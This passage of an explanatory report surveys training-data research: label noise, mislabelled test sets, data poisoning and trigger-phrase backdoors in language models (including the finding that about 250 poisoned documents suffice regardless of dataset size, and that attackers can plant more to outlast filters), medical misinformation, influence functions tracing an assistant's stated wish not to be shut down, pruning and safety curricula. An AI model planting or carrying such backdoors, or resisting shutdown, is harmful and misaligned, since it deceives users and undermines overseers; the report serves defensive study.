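Suppose a dataset of handwritten digits has, on average, 100 random labels for every reliable one. A random label is right one time in ten, so among 101 labels for images of a three, about 11 are "three" and about 10 are each of the other digits. With 1,010 labels, "three" leads each rival by 10 on average, but chance typically shifts the difference by about 14, which can hide the lead. With 101,000 labels, the lead is about 1,000 and the typical shift is about 145. More data helps here, even though 89 percent of the labels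 are still wrong, because the wrong labels are spread evenly across the other nine digits.

Training on noisier labels requires a much larger dataset. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of labels therefore rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves the limit of this tolerance when all wrong labels are equally likely. With K classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90 percent, just above the 89 percent of labels that were wrong in the MNIST experiment. When Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more likely than others,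 accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

In these experiments, a wrong label could depend on the class of an image but not on the image itself. The wheelchair error does depend on the image, because it affects only pedestrians who use wheelchairs. If they make up 2 percent of the pedestrians in a dataset, 98 percent of the pedestrian labels are correct, but every label for a wheelchair user is wrong.

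### Errors in test data

A model in training can average over many labels, but a test compares each answer with a single label. If that label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability, and five people judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet about 6 percent were. Experts also checked some ImageNet pictures that the program had not flagged, and the researchers then estimated that the true figure for ImageNet was closer to 20 percent. More than half of the additional errors were pictures for which two labels were correct.

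With this many wrong labels, a developer can't verify a low failure rate automatically. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand. If 3.3 percent of the labels are wrong, even a perfect system would appear to fail about 100 of those tests. A larger test set with the same share of errors doesn't help. The developer could check the apparent failures by hand, but would miss the cases where the system makes the same mistake as the labellers, because those count as passes.

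Large models seem prone to picking up labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but Northcutt and colleagues also ranked them on just the 1,428 pictures for which people had agreed on a different label. On these, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is to be expected, since an answer that matches the wrong label cannot match the right one. Still, NASNet could hardly have matched so many wrong labels without picking up the labellers' habits. The study does not establish whether it learned them from the training labels or whether its designers had tuned it to score well on this test.

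### The 250-document experiment

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of training examples that make a model misbehave. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, a larger dataset offers some protection because the attacker must supply more text, which would be 260 million tokens for a dataset of 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, regardless of the dataset's size. They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

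The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they trained each version three times.

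The poisoned documents were designed to create a backdoor, misbehaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Here, the model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of its answers, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

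| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest in the table, and the extra text did not protect them.

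Souly and colleagues repeated the test with fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that turns a general language model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time with about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

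### Limits of the experiment

In the main runs, model size rose with dataset size. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution. The runs that kept model size fixed varied the data only fourfold, from half the usual amount to double. The fine-tuning runs varied the data a hundredfold at a fixed model size, but they started from a model that had already learned language and only needed to change its behaviour.

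The models in the study had at most 13 billion parameters and were trained on at most 260 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4's training text is 127 times as large. The backdoors tested in pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text) were also simple ones that made a model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. The researchers leave open whether an attacker would need more documents to teach something complicated, such as harmful actions by a software agent in particular circumstances.

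The German backdoor also weakened slowly when the team continued to train a model on clean text. Training that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had the German backdoor on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30 percent. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not. The team also cites earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

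### Why a trigger is easier to learn than a flood

The result seems to conflict with the signal-to-noise argument of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua. Stated as a number of rare examples, their condition for learning a case that makes up a fraction p of T examples is

pT ≥ √(T/d)

With d fixed, 22 times as much data would require 4.7 times as many rare examples. In the main poisoning runs, the number needed was between 100 and 250 at every size, so it cannot have grown more than 2.5-fold.

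This doesn't clearly refute the formula, because d is the number of dimensions over which the noise spreads, and larger models have more of them. If d had grown fourfold, the required number would have grown only 2.3-fold, which fits between 100 and 250. At a fixed model size, four times the data should double the number, which also fits. However, the backdoors appeared at similar points in training and with similar strength, which makes even a doubling less likely. The fine-tuning result is much harder to reconcile with the formula, because a hundred times the data should have required ten times as many poisoned examples, but the number rose only from 30 to 34.

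The most likely explanation is that a trigger and a road hazard differ in ways the formula doesn't account for. The trigger is the same phrase every time, so all 250 documents push the model in the same direction. Natural rare cases vary, and *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations from dashcam videos, describes how much can change at once in a road work zone: cones, barrels and temporary signs, lane closures that contradict the map, and workers directing traffic by hand. If 250 recordings cover 50 distinct situations, the model gets an average of only five examples of each.

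Ordinary data also interferes less with learning a trigger than with learning to stop for deep water on the road. A nonsense phrase used as a trigger appears almost nowhere else, so clean documents do little to change the model's response to it. But thousands of driving scenes show harmless puddles, where the right response is to keep driving, and each one makes it harder for the model to learn that a car should stop for deeper water.

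The attacker's task is also easier, because the backdoor only has to work on the phrase the attacker planted, whereas a car has to recognise floods that look unlike any in its training data. A document also provides much more training signal than a label. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a language model learns from its prediction of each one.

An experimenter could test this explanation by gradually making the trigger more varied and counting how many examples the model needs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists backdoors that respond to a style of writing rather than a fixed phrase. If these backdoors also needed only a few hundred examples regardless of dataset size, variety would not be what makes natural rare cases hard.

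### False medical information

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as in 250 of Souly's documents.

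False statements about a drug, unlike a nonsense phrase, compete with true statements in the training data. The study's supplementary information lists how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common subjects, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. A few hundred false documents would be a tiny minority of the text on blood pressure, but they might outnumber the accurate documents about an obscure drug. Rolnick's networks failed roughly when a wrong label became as common as the right one, and something similar may happen with facts.

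If so, a larger dataset dilutes misinformation only when it adds accurate text on the same subject. Another trillion tokens about sport and celebrities would not dilute misinformation about the obscure drug.

Standard tests may not reveal the damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes models that gave more harmful advice as the poisoned share of their fine-tuning data increased, while their scores on medical benchmarks stayed level. Alber and colleagues therefore propose checking the medical statements in a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. A developer can use this method without finding the false documents, but it cannot confirm a relationship that the database lacks.

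### Defences

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes defences against bad data that a developer can use before, during or after training. Before training, software can remove suspicious examples. During training, the algorithm can favour examples that seem reliable. Afterwards, the developer can use a small set of clean data to look for signs of a backdoor or to remove it with further training. The methods used during and after training require access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send questions to a commercial model cannot apply them.

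If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, filtering the data before training can prevent it, but an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. A filter that catches 60 percent of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which was too few in Souly's experiment. If the attacker plants 2,500, even a filter that catches 90 percent leaves 250, and 2,500 is still a tiny share of a web-scale dataset. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents.

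Filters can miss poisoned data entirely. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. It tested several filters, in some cases giving the defender a full description of the attack. One filter had a language model read a thousand samples, identify suspicious themes and remove any samples that matched. For comparison, the researchers also deleted a tenth of the samples at random.

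Developers can also control where the data comes from. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security for language models, recommends cryptographic signatures and records of each dataset's origin. A signature shows who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents were sound when the supplier signed it. Most web pages have no signature. The review still describes the poisoning of large training pipelines as an open problem, partly because poisoned documents can resemble legitimate ones.

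### Bad data that helps

Removing everything undesirable can also have drawbacks. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text and increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make the finished models less toxic, mainly by steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifting the activity away from it while the model writes.

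The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for one set of test prompts, along with the loss on ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

| Steering | Toxicity, filtered text only | Toxicity, with 10% from 4chan | Loss, filtered text only | Loss, with 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
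| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the unsteered model more toxic. With weak steering, however, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it was under strong steering, and its loss was lower. On a second set of prompts, the toxicity result reversed. The model trained on 4chan text scored 20.1 with weak steering, while the other model scored 13.3 with strong steering.

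Li and colleagues think that a model which has seen little toxic text mixes up toxicity with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs unrelated abilities. They found support for this in a very small artificial model, where a pattern became easier to separate from the others as its share of the data rose. The 4chan text also helped with a common training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity after that training was 27.5 with the 4chan text and 38.9 without it, though the loss was slightly higher with it, at 2.73 compared with 2.71. The 4chan text gave hardly any benefit with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.

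Developers can use this approach only if they know what they want to suppress and have examples of it, as they do with abusive language but not with a backdoor they are unaware of. They also have to find out by experiment how many examples to include. In these models, toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10 percent of the training data, and rose again when it made up more.

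## Does more training data make a model harder to explain?

To explain a model's output, an engineer can work out what the model's parts compute or search the training data for the examples that caused the output. More data does not obviously make the parts harder to understand, and in some small experiments it has made them easier to understand. Tracing an output to training examples does get harder with more data, because there are more examples to check and each one usually has less effect on the output.

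### Understanding single units

Each unit in an image network responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. If a unit responds only to feathers, an engineer can describe what it contributes. There was reason to expect scale to make units easier to understand, because a larger model has more units, so each could represent fewer things, and because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether it did.

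Participants saw nine images to which a unit responded strongly and nine to which it responded weakly, then chose which of two further images produced the stronger response. Someone who guessed would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine models, and 76,000 of those answers passed their quality checks.

Participants scored about 80 percent on every model. Two designs each came in two versions, one trained on 1 million ImageNet pictures and the other on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The researchers found no practically important difference between the versions. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

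Even 80 percent overstates how well people understood the units, because the test used the images that produced the most extreme responses. Scores dropped sharply for both models tested when the images were slightly less extreme, from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. A person may therefore recognise what a unit responds to most but be unable to predict its response to an ordinary image.

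The study is weaker evidence about dataset size than its title suggests. The versions trained on 400 million pictures learned from captions instead of category labels, so the effects of more data and of captions may have cancelled out. Zimmermann and colleagues also designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed smaller ones. They noticed that in the versions trained on more data, units in later layers were easier to understand than units in early layers.

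In a follow-up, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann's team replaced human participants with software that predicts their scores. Across more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, the more accurate models tended to have less understandable units. The models differ in many ways besides their training data, so this doesn't show that data was the cause.

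Single units may also be the wrong thing to study, because a network can represent a feature as a pattern across many units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of such patterns from a commercial language model, many of which people could describe. They did not compare models trained on different amounts of data.

### Stored examples and general features

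In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues varied the amount of training data, but in tiny artificial models. Each training example was a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. The model had to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Two numbers cannot hold 10,000 separate features, so training determined which information the model kept.

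With few training examples, the model gave each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space and reconstructed it from memory. With many, it gave directions to a handful of individual features, which it could detect in new lists. In between, it did neither well, and its error on new lists rose before falling again.

More data made these models easier to explain. An engineer can describe a general feature in a way that applies to new inputs, but can learn little from a list of memorised examples about how the model will treat anything else. A large model trained on real data probably contains both, because real datasets of any size include rare examples that are useful to memorise.

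### Reading information with probes

Researchers can test whether a model represents a piece of information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read that information from the model's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* used probes to read driving models' predictions of where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Each probe chose one of 64 squares around the car. The researchers compared each probe with another given only the model's raw input, to measure what the model itself had added.

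For a model that imitates recorded driving, this advantage grew with dataset size up to about 10,000 training scenes and then levelled off. With more data, the model learned to ignore distant vehicles, but it still did not distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Before simulated collisions, the probe's signal concentrated near the car only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

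The researchers also altered the model's internal prediction for another vehicle and used a probe to read the model's planned path. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases, so the model uses these predictions at least some of the time. The late signal is therefore a plausible explanation for the collisions, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the model might store the information earlier in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

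Here more data made the model's knowledge more visible, up to a point. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, report a related effect of model size. They trained probes to detect content such as false statements and harmful requests, and measured how often a probe ranked a harmless example above a harmful one. With a million labelled examples of true and false statements, this error fell from 18 percent for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 5.6 percent for one with 72 billion. The probe on the larger model also needed only 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, compared with 8,200 for the smaller model.

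Wu and Wei varied the size of the model and the number of labels for the probe, not the amount of text used to train the model, so their result provides little direct evidence about dataset size. It does count against the idea that larger models are more opaque in every respect. But a probe that detects a false statement doesn't explain how the model recognised it.

### How influence functions work

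Tracing an output to the training data starts from a counterfactual question: what would the model have done if a particular example had been missing? The direct way to answer it is to remove the example and retrain. For a billion examples, that would take a billion training runs. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate the answer from one trained model by combining three quantities:

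1. The test gradient gives the change in the loss on the output under investigation for a small change in each parameter.
2. The training gradient gives the same information for the loss on one training example, and so the direction in which that example pushes the parameters.
3. The curvature, H, measures how sharply the average training loss bends around the trained parameters. Where it is high, the other examples hold the parameters in place, and one example's push moves them less.

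With n training examples, removing one of them changes the test loss by approximately

(1/n) × test gradientᵀ × H⁻¹ × training gradient

Suppose a model's only parameter, θ, is its prediction of how many minutes late a bus will be. It learns from three delays, of 1, 2 and 6 minutes, and its loss is half the squared error. The best value of θ is the average, 3. The next bus is 5 minutes late, so the test loss is ½ × 2² = 2. The test gradient is θ − 5 = −2, so a higher θ would reduce the test loss. The curvature of the loss is 1.

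| Training delay | Training gradient (θ − delay) | Estimated change in test loss if removed | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | −1.33 | −1.50 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| 6 minutes | −3 | +2.00 | +4.13 |

The estimate correctly identifies the six-minute delay as the only example that helped, but it understates its effect by more than half. This is because the formula assumes a tiny change, and removing one of three examples is a large one. With a million examples, the error would be negligible.

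Neural networks introduce errors that more data does not remove, because the formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop training earlier, and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well.

The computation required grows with the size of both the model and the dataset. The bus model has one curvature value, but a model with N parameters has N². For 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10^21 entries, far too many to store or invert. The method also needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient takes more computation in a larger model. Even with an efficient approximation of H, searching the whole dataset of a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, takes about a hundred times as much computation.

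### The first use on large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the curvature one layer at a time, so that part of the calculation took little compute. Computing gradients for the whole training corpus, however, would have cost as much as training the model, which they estimated at millions of dollars, and a simple search would have had to repeat this for every query. They therefore searched only part of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, and used each gradient for many queries.

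One query was an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the statement but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Such a passage is more informative about where the behaviour came from, but a keyword search would probably miss it.

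Influence was also widely spread. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries with plotted results, no single passage would have made the output even three times as likely. An accurate account of what caused an output may therefore be a list of thousands of passages, each with a small effect.

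This is consistent with Henighan's toy models. If a model learns a general feature from many examples, people may find the feature easier to understand, but no single example will account for it. More data could therefore improve explanations based on features while weakening those based on individual training examples.

Grosse and colleagues checked their results against a more compute-intensive calculation of how the finished model would shift if one example had extra weight while the model stayed close to its existing behaviour. For language models, they made this comparison only at 810 million parameters. They did not check their results by retraining.

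### Searching a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 160 billion tokens used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage into 65,536 numbers and saves them, so it can handle a new query without running every passage through the model again. For the corpus's 365 million passages, this means storing about 24 trillion numbers.

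Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained the finished model for one extra step on a retrieved passage and measured whether the answer became more likely. Passages that TrackStar found had more effect than those found by BM25, a standard keyword search. But BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. Many of the influential passages instead reinforced general expectations, for example about which names are common.

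As model size and training data increased, influential passages overlapped more with passages that stated the fact. In this respect, scale makes a model easier to explain, because a person can more easily see why a passage matters if it states the fact. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for the search. The one-step test also measures the effect of repeating a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect it had the first time.

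Some later studies with 8-billion-parameter models searched less text. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) covered 99,642 sequences, about 51 million tokens, from a corpus that its researchers assumed was part of the model's training data. They too tested the results with a single training step.

### Checking attribution by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test on much smaller models. They trained one model on all the data and a second without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical pattern, such as "himself" or "herself" referring back to the subject. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences were probably the cause, and an attribution method should rank them highly. They did the same with facts.

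Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens but applied the attribution methods to samples of about 5 million sentences, because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much computation. The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. They also cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

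| Study | Model | Text searched | How the researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Up to 52 billion parameters | At least 5 billion tokens | A more expensive calculation, on a smaller model |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 160 billion tokens | One extra training step |
| *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* | 8 billion parameters | 51 million tokens | One extra training step |
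| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium | About 5 million sentences | Retraining without the relevant sentences |

Retraining takes a lot of computation even at small scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for this check, or nearly eight months on one GPU.

Retraining is also partly random. Two models trained on the same data can differ because they saw the examples in a different order, and removing one example may change the model less than changing the order does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore warns that a method can agree with retraining results without being better at finding the right documents.

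Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the analysis. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect a model's values, ran the attribution ten times with the training documents in different orders. In every run, it also left out subsets of the documents, and the estimates correctly ranked the effects of leaving them out. But the study covered only fine-tuning, and its attribution method works backwards through every training step. Sindlinger and colleagues left that method out of their comparison because it doesn't scale well to many queries.

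### Exact matches in the training text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches for passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text, without using gradients. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It can search about 4.6 trillion tokens within seconds, using the kind of index that auditors use to search a corpus.

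The software first finds the longest stretches of the answer that also occur in the training text. It keeps the most distinctive ones, because a phrase such as "on the other hand" would match millions of documents. It then retrieves documents that contain those stretches and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole conversation. A user might see that a suspicious claim appears in a particular blog post.

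When OLMoTrace matches a model's words to a training document, the match shows that the words were in the training data but not that the document caused the model to produce them. If an answer states that Dante was born in Florence, OLMoTrace may find the same words on one website, but the model could have learned the fact from thousands of others and would give the same answer without that page. It could also have learned the fact from a paraphrase or translation that the search missed. The OLMoTrace paper cautions against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the model's output.

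Kandpal and colleagues came closer to proving cause by retraining a model without the relevant documents, but they removed documents in groups, so their experiment did not show which individual document mattered. An exact match may be enough for someone investigating possible copying or a leaked exam question, since they often only need to know whether the text was in the training data.

### Is attribution practical for safety work?

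The National Academies committee describes attribution as a "data debugger". If a car's classifier recognises pedestrians partly by the pavement under their feet, the training examples behind its mistakes might reveal this shortcut, and the developers could then add pictures of people on the road. The committee finds such methods labour-intensive and calls for more scalable ones.

Software can now search trillions of tokens for exact matches, but searches for influential passages have covered only about 160 billion, roughly a two-hundredth of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on. The strictest checks of influence, which involve retraining models, have used far smaller models and datasets.

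Much of the work also remains, because someone has to read the retrieved examples and decide whether they explain the output. Chang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether passages supported a fact. When people checked a sample, 13 percent of the passages the model had accepted did not support the fact, and 11 percent of those it had rejected did.

Finding the cause of a failure doesn't necessarily show how to fix it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation, and that the examples with the most influence in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. The large attribution studies also concern text, so to explain why a car failed to recognise a pedestrian, an engineer would need similar methods for camera and laser data, and access to the recordings the manufacturer used for training.

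## Can a smaller, selected dataset replace a larger one?

A developer can often discard part of a dataset without making the model worse, because many examples repeat information found in others. Training on the smaller dataset takes less compute, and its contents are easier to inspect. But rare conditions have few examples, and a selection rule can easily remove those along with the redundant ones.

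### How selection works

Developers usually remove duplicates first. Hashing misses items that have the same meaning but different wording. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) describes SemDeDup, a method for finding them. It runs every item through a trained model, groups items that produce similar internal activity, and flags nearly identical pairs within each group.

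Developers also score web text for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common method: train a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from a small collection of good writing, then keep the highest-scoring pages. Models trained on those pages do better on practical tasks, though not necessarily at predicting text from the good collection. The selected pages can even be better training data than the good collection, apparently because the classifier would have rejected some of that collection too.

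Pruning removes examples that are sound but redundant. A developer trains a rough model, measures how difficult each example is for it, and keeps only the hardest or the easiest. Difficulty can mean the size of the model's error after brief training, or how often the model gets an example right and later gets it wrong. Curriculum learning keeps every example and changes only the order, usually from easy to hard.

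### Why pruning might beat the power law

In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued that error falls slowly with more data, following a power law, because most new examples add little to what a model has already learned. If so, choosing examples well could make error fall faster than a power law.

Suppose a classifier has to learn the temperature at which a wet road freezes, from readings labelled "ice" or "no ice". If 1,000 readings are scattered over ten degrees, neighbouring readings are about a hundredth of a degree apart. Only two of them matter, the warmest with ice and the coldest without. A classifier trained on those two would place the freezing point as accurately as one trained on all 1,000. To place it ten times as accurately, the developer would have to collect 10,000 readings but could still train on just two of them.

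Sorscher and colleagues analysed a simple classifier whose inputs each consist of many numbers. With randomly chosen examples, its error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the developer keeps only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, the error can fall exponentially with the number kept. However, the developer has to discard a larger share as the original dataset grows. If the share stays fixed, the error goes back to falling in inverse proportion to the number kept. This pruning therefore reduces training but not data collection, since the developer needs an ever larger dataset to choose from.

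Keeping the hard examples, which lie near the decision boundary, is best only when data is abundant. When data is scarce, it is better to keep easy examples, because the model can learn from them roughly where the boundary lies. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) later proved a version of the result, in which the best choice depends on the number of examples relative to the number of inputs.

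The gain also depends on how well the developer can rank the examples. In the theory, a rough model does the ranking. If its boundary is 10 degrees away from the true boundary, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

In tests on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, error fell faster than a power law, but Sorscher and colleagues could discard only about 20 percent of ImageNet without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score generally fails when a developer keeps 30 percent of the data or less, so it cannot beat the power law. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) is more favorable to discarding data, but its theory does not yet cover non-linear models, including deep networks.

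### A larger test on web text

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether text filters still help when computing power is plentiful. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. A filter for English kept 28.2 percent of the tokens, a common set of rules called RefinedWeb kept 13 percent, and DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1 percent.

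A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to match the same model trained on four of the five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes over the text, did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version. Even on English test text, they did better with the unfiltered text than with the version filtered to keep only English. Adding pages with their words shuffled into random order improved the 330-million-parameter model in most of the mixtures tested, perhaps because shuffled pages still show which words appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

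Mohri and colleagues project that the full 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would outperform RefinedWeb once training uses about 10^30 calculations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, so they expect filtering to remain important for developers with limited computing power. The projection extrapolates to a dataset 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

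These results are compatible with Sorscher's. Selection lets a model reach a given error with less computation. The full dataset contains everything in the selection and more, and with unlimited computation, a large enough model can learn the useful part without much harm from the rest. Mohri and colleagues expect an exception when text is consistently wrong, such as when many pages give Copenhagen as the capital of France. They found few such pages, though the number varied by subject. For test questions on medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it.

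### Safety training with fewer examples

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested whether a better order can make up for less data in safety training. They used a standard method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. They started with open models whose safety training someone had removed. Their staged method changes the order of the pairs:

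1. The model answers each prompt. Software compares the meaning of its answer with the safe and the unsafe one, and rates the pair as harder the closer the model's answer is to the unsafe one.
2. The researchers sort the pairs by difficulty and divide them into three stages.
3. Within each stage, the model first trains on the easiest pairs, and harder ones join gradually.
4. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference point. Training penalises large departures from the reference point.

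The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts that differ from those used in training. The smaller dataset combines two older ones.

| Model and dataset | Standard training, all data | Staged, 50% of data | Staged, 75% | Staged, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BeaverTails (45,175 pairs) | 58.5 | 24.4 | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, smaller dataset (10,931 pairs) | 32.9 | 46.0 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
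| LLaMA-3-8B, smaller dataset (10,931 pairs) | 23.6 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

On BeaverTails, the method reduced harmful answers more than adding data did. With half the data, it cut Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 58.5 to 24.4 percent, and doubling the data lowered the rate by about one more percentage point. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences within the range of 20.8 to 24.4 percent may be chance. The method helped LLaMA-3-8B much less, lowering its rate from 72.2 to 65.6 percent.

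More data helped Qwen3-8B on the smaller dataset, where harmful answers fell from 46 percent with half the pairs to 4 percent with all of them. BeaverTails has about ten pairs for each prompt, so a random half probably still includes most of the prompts, and halving it may mainly remove repetition.

Results from the smaller dataset also support checking labels. Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 pairs and kept the 11.8 percent in which a language model judged the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe. In one of the two sources, 82 percent of the preferred answers were unsafe. A model given standard training on the cleaned pairs produced far fewer harmful answers than one trained the same way on four times as many BeaverTails pairs, although the datasets differ in other ways.

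The order of training also helped with subjects that the data barely covered. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1 percent of the prompts in the cleaned dataset. Across three models, the share of harmful answers on that subject fell from 24.2 percent with standard training to 3.8 percent with the staged method.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

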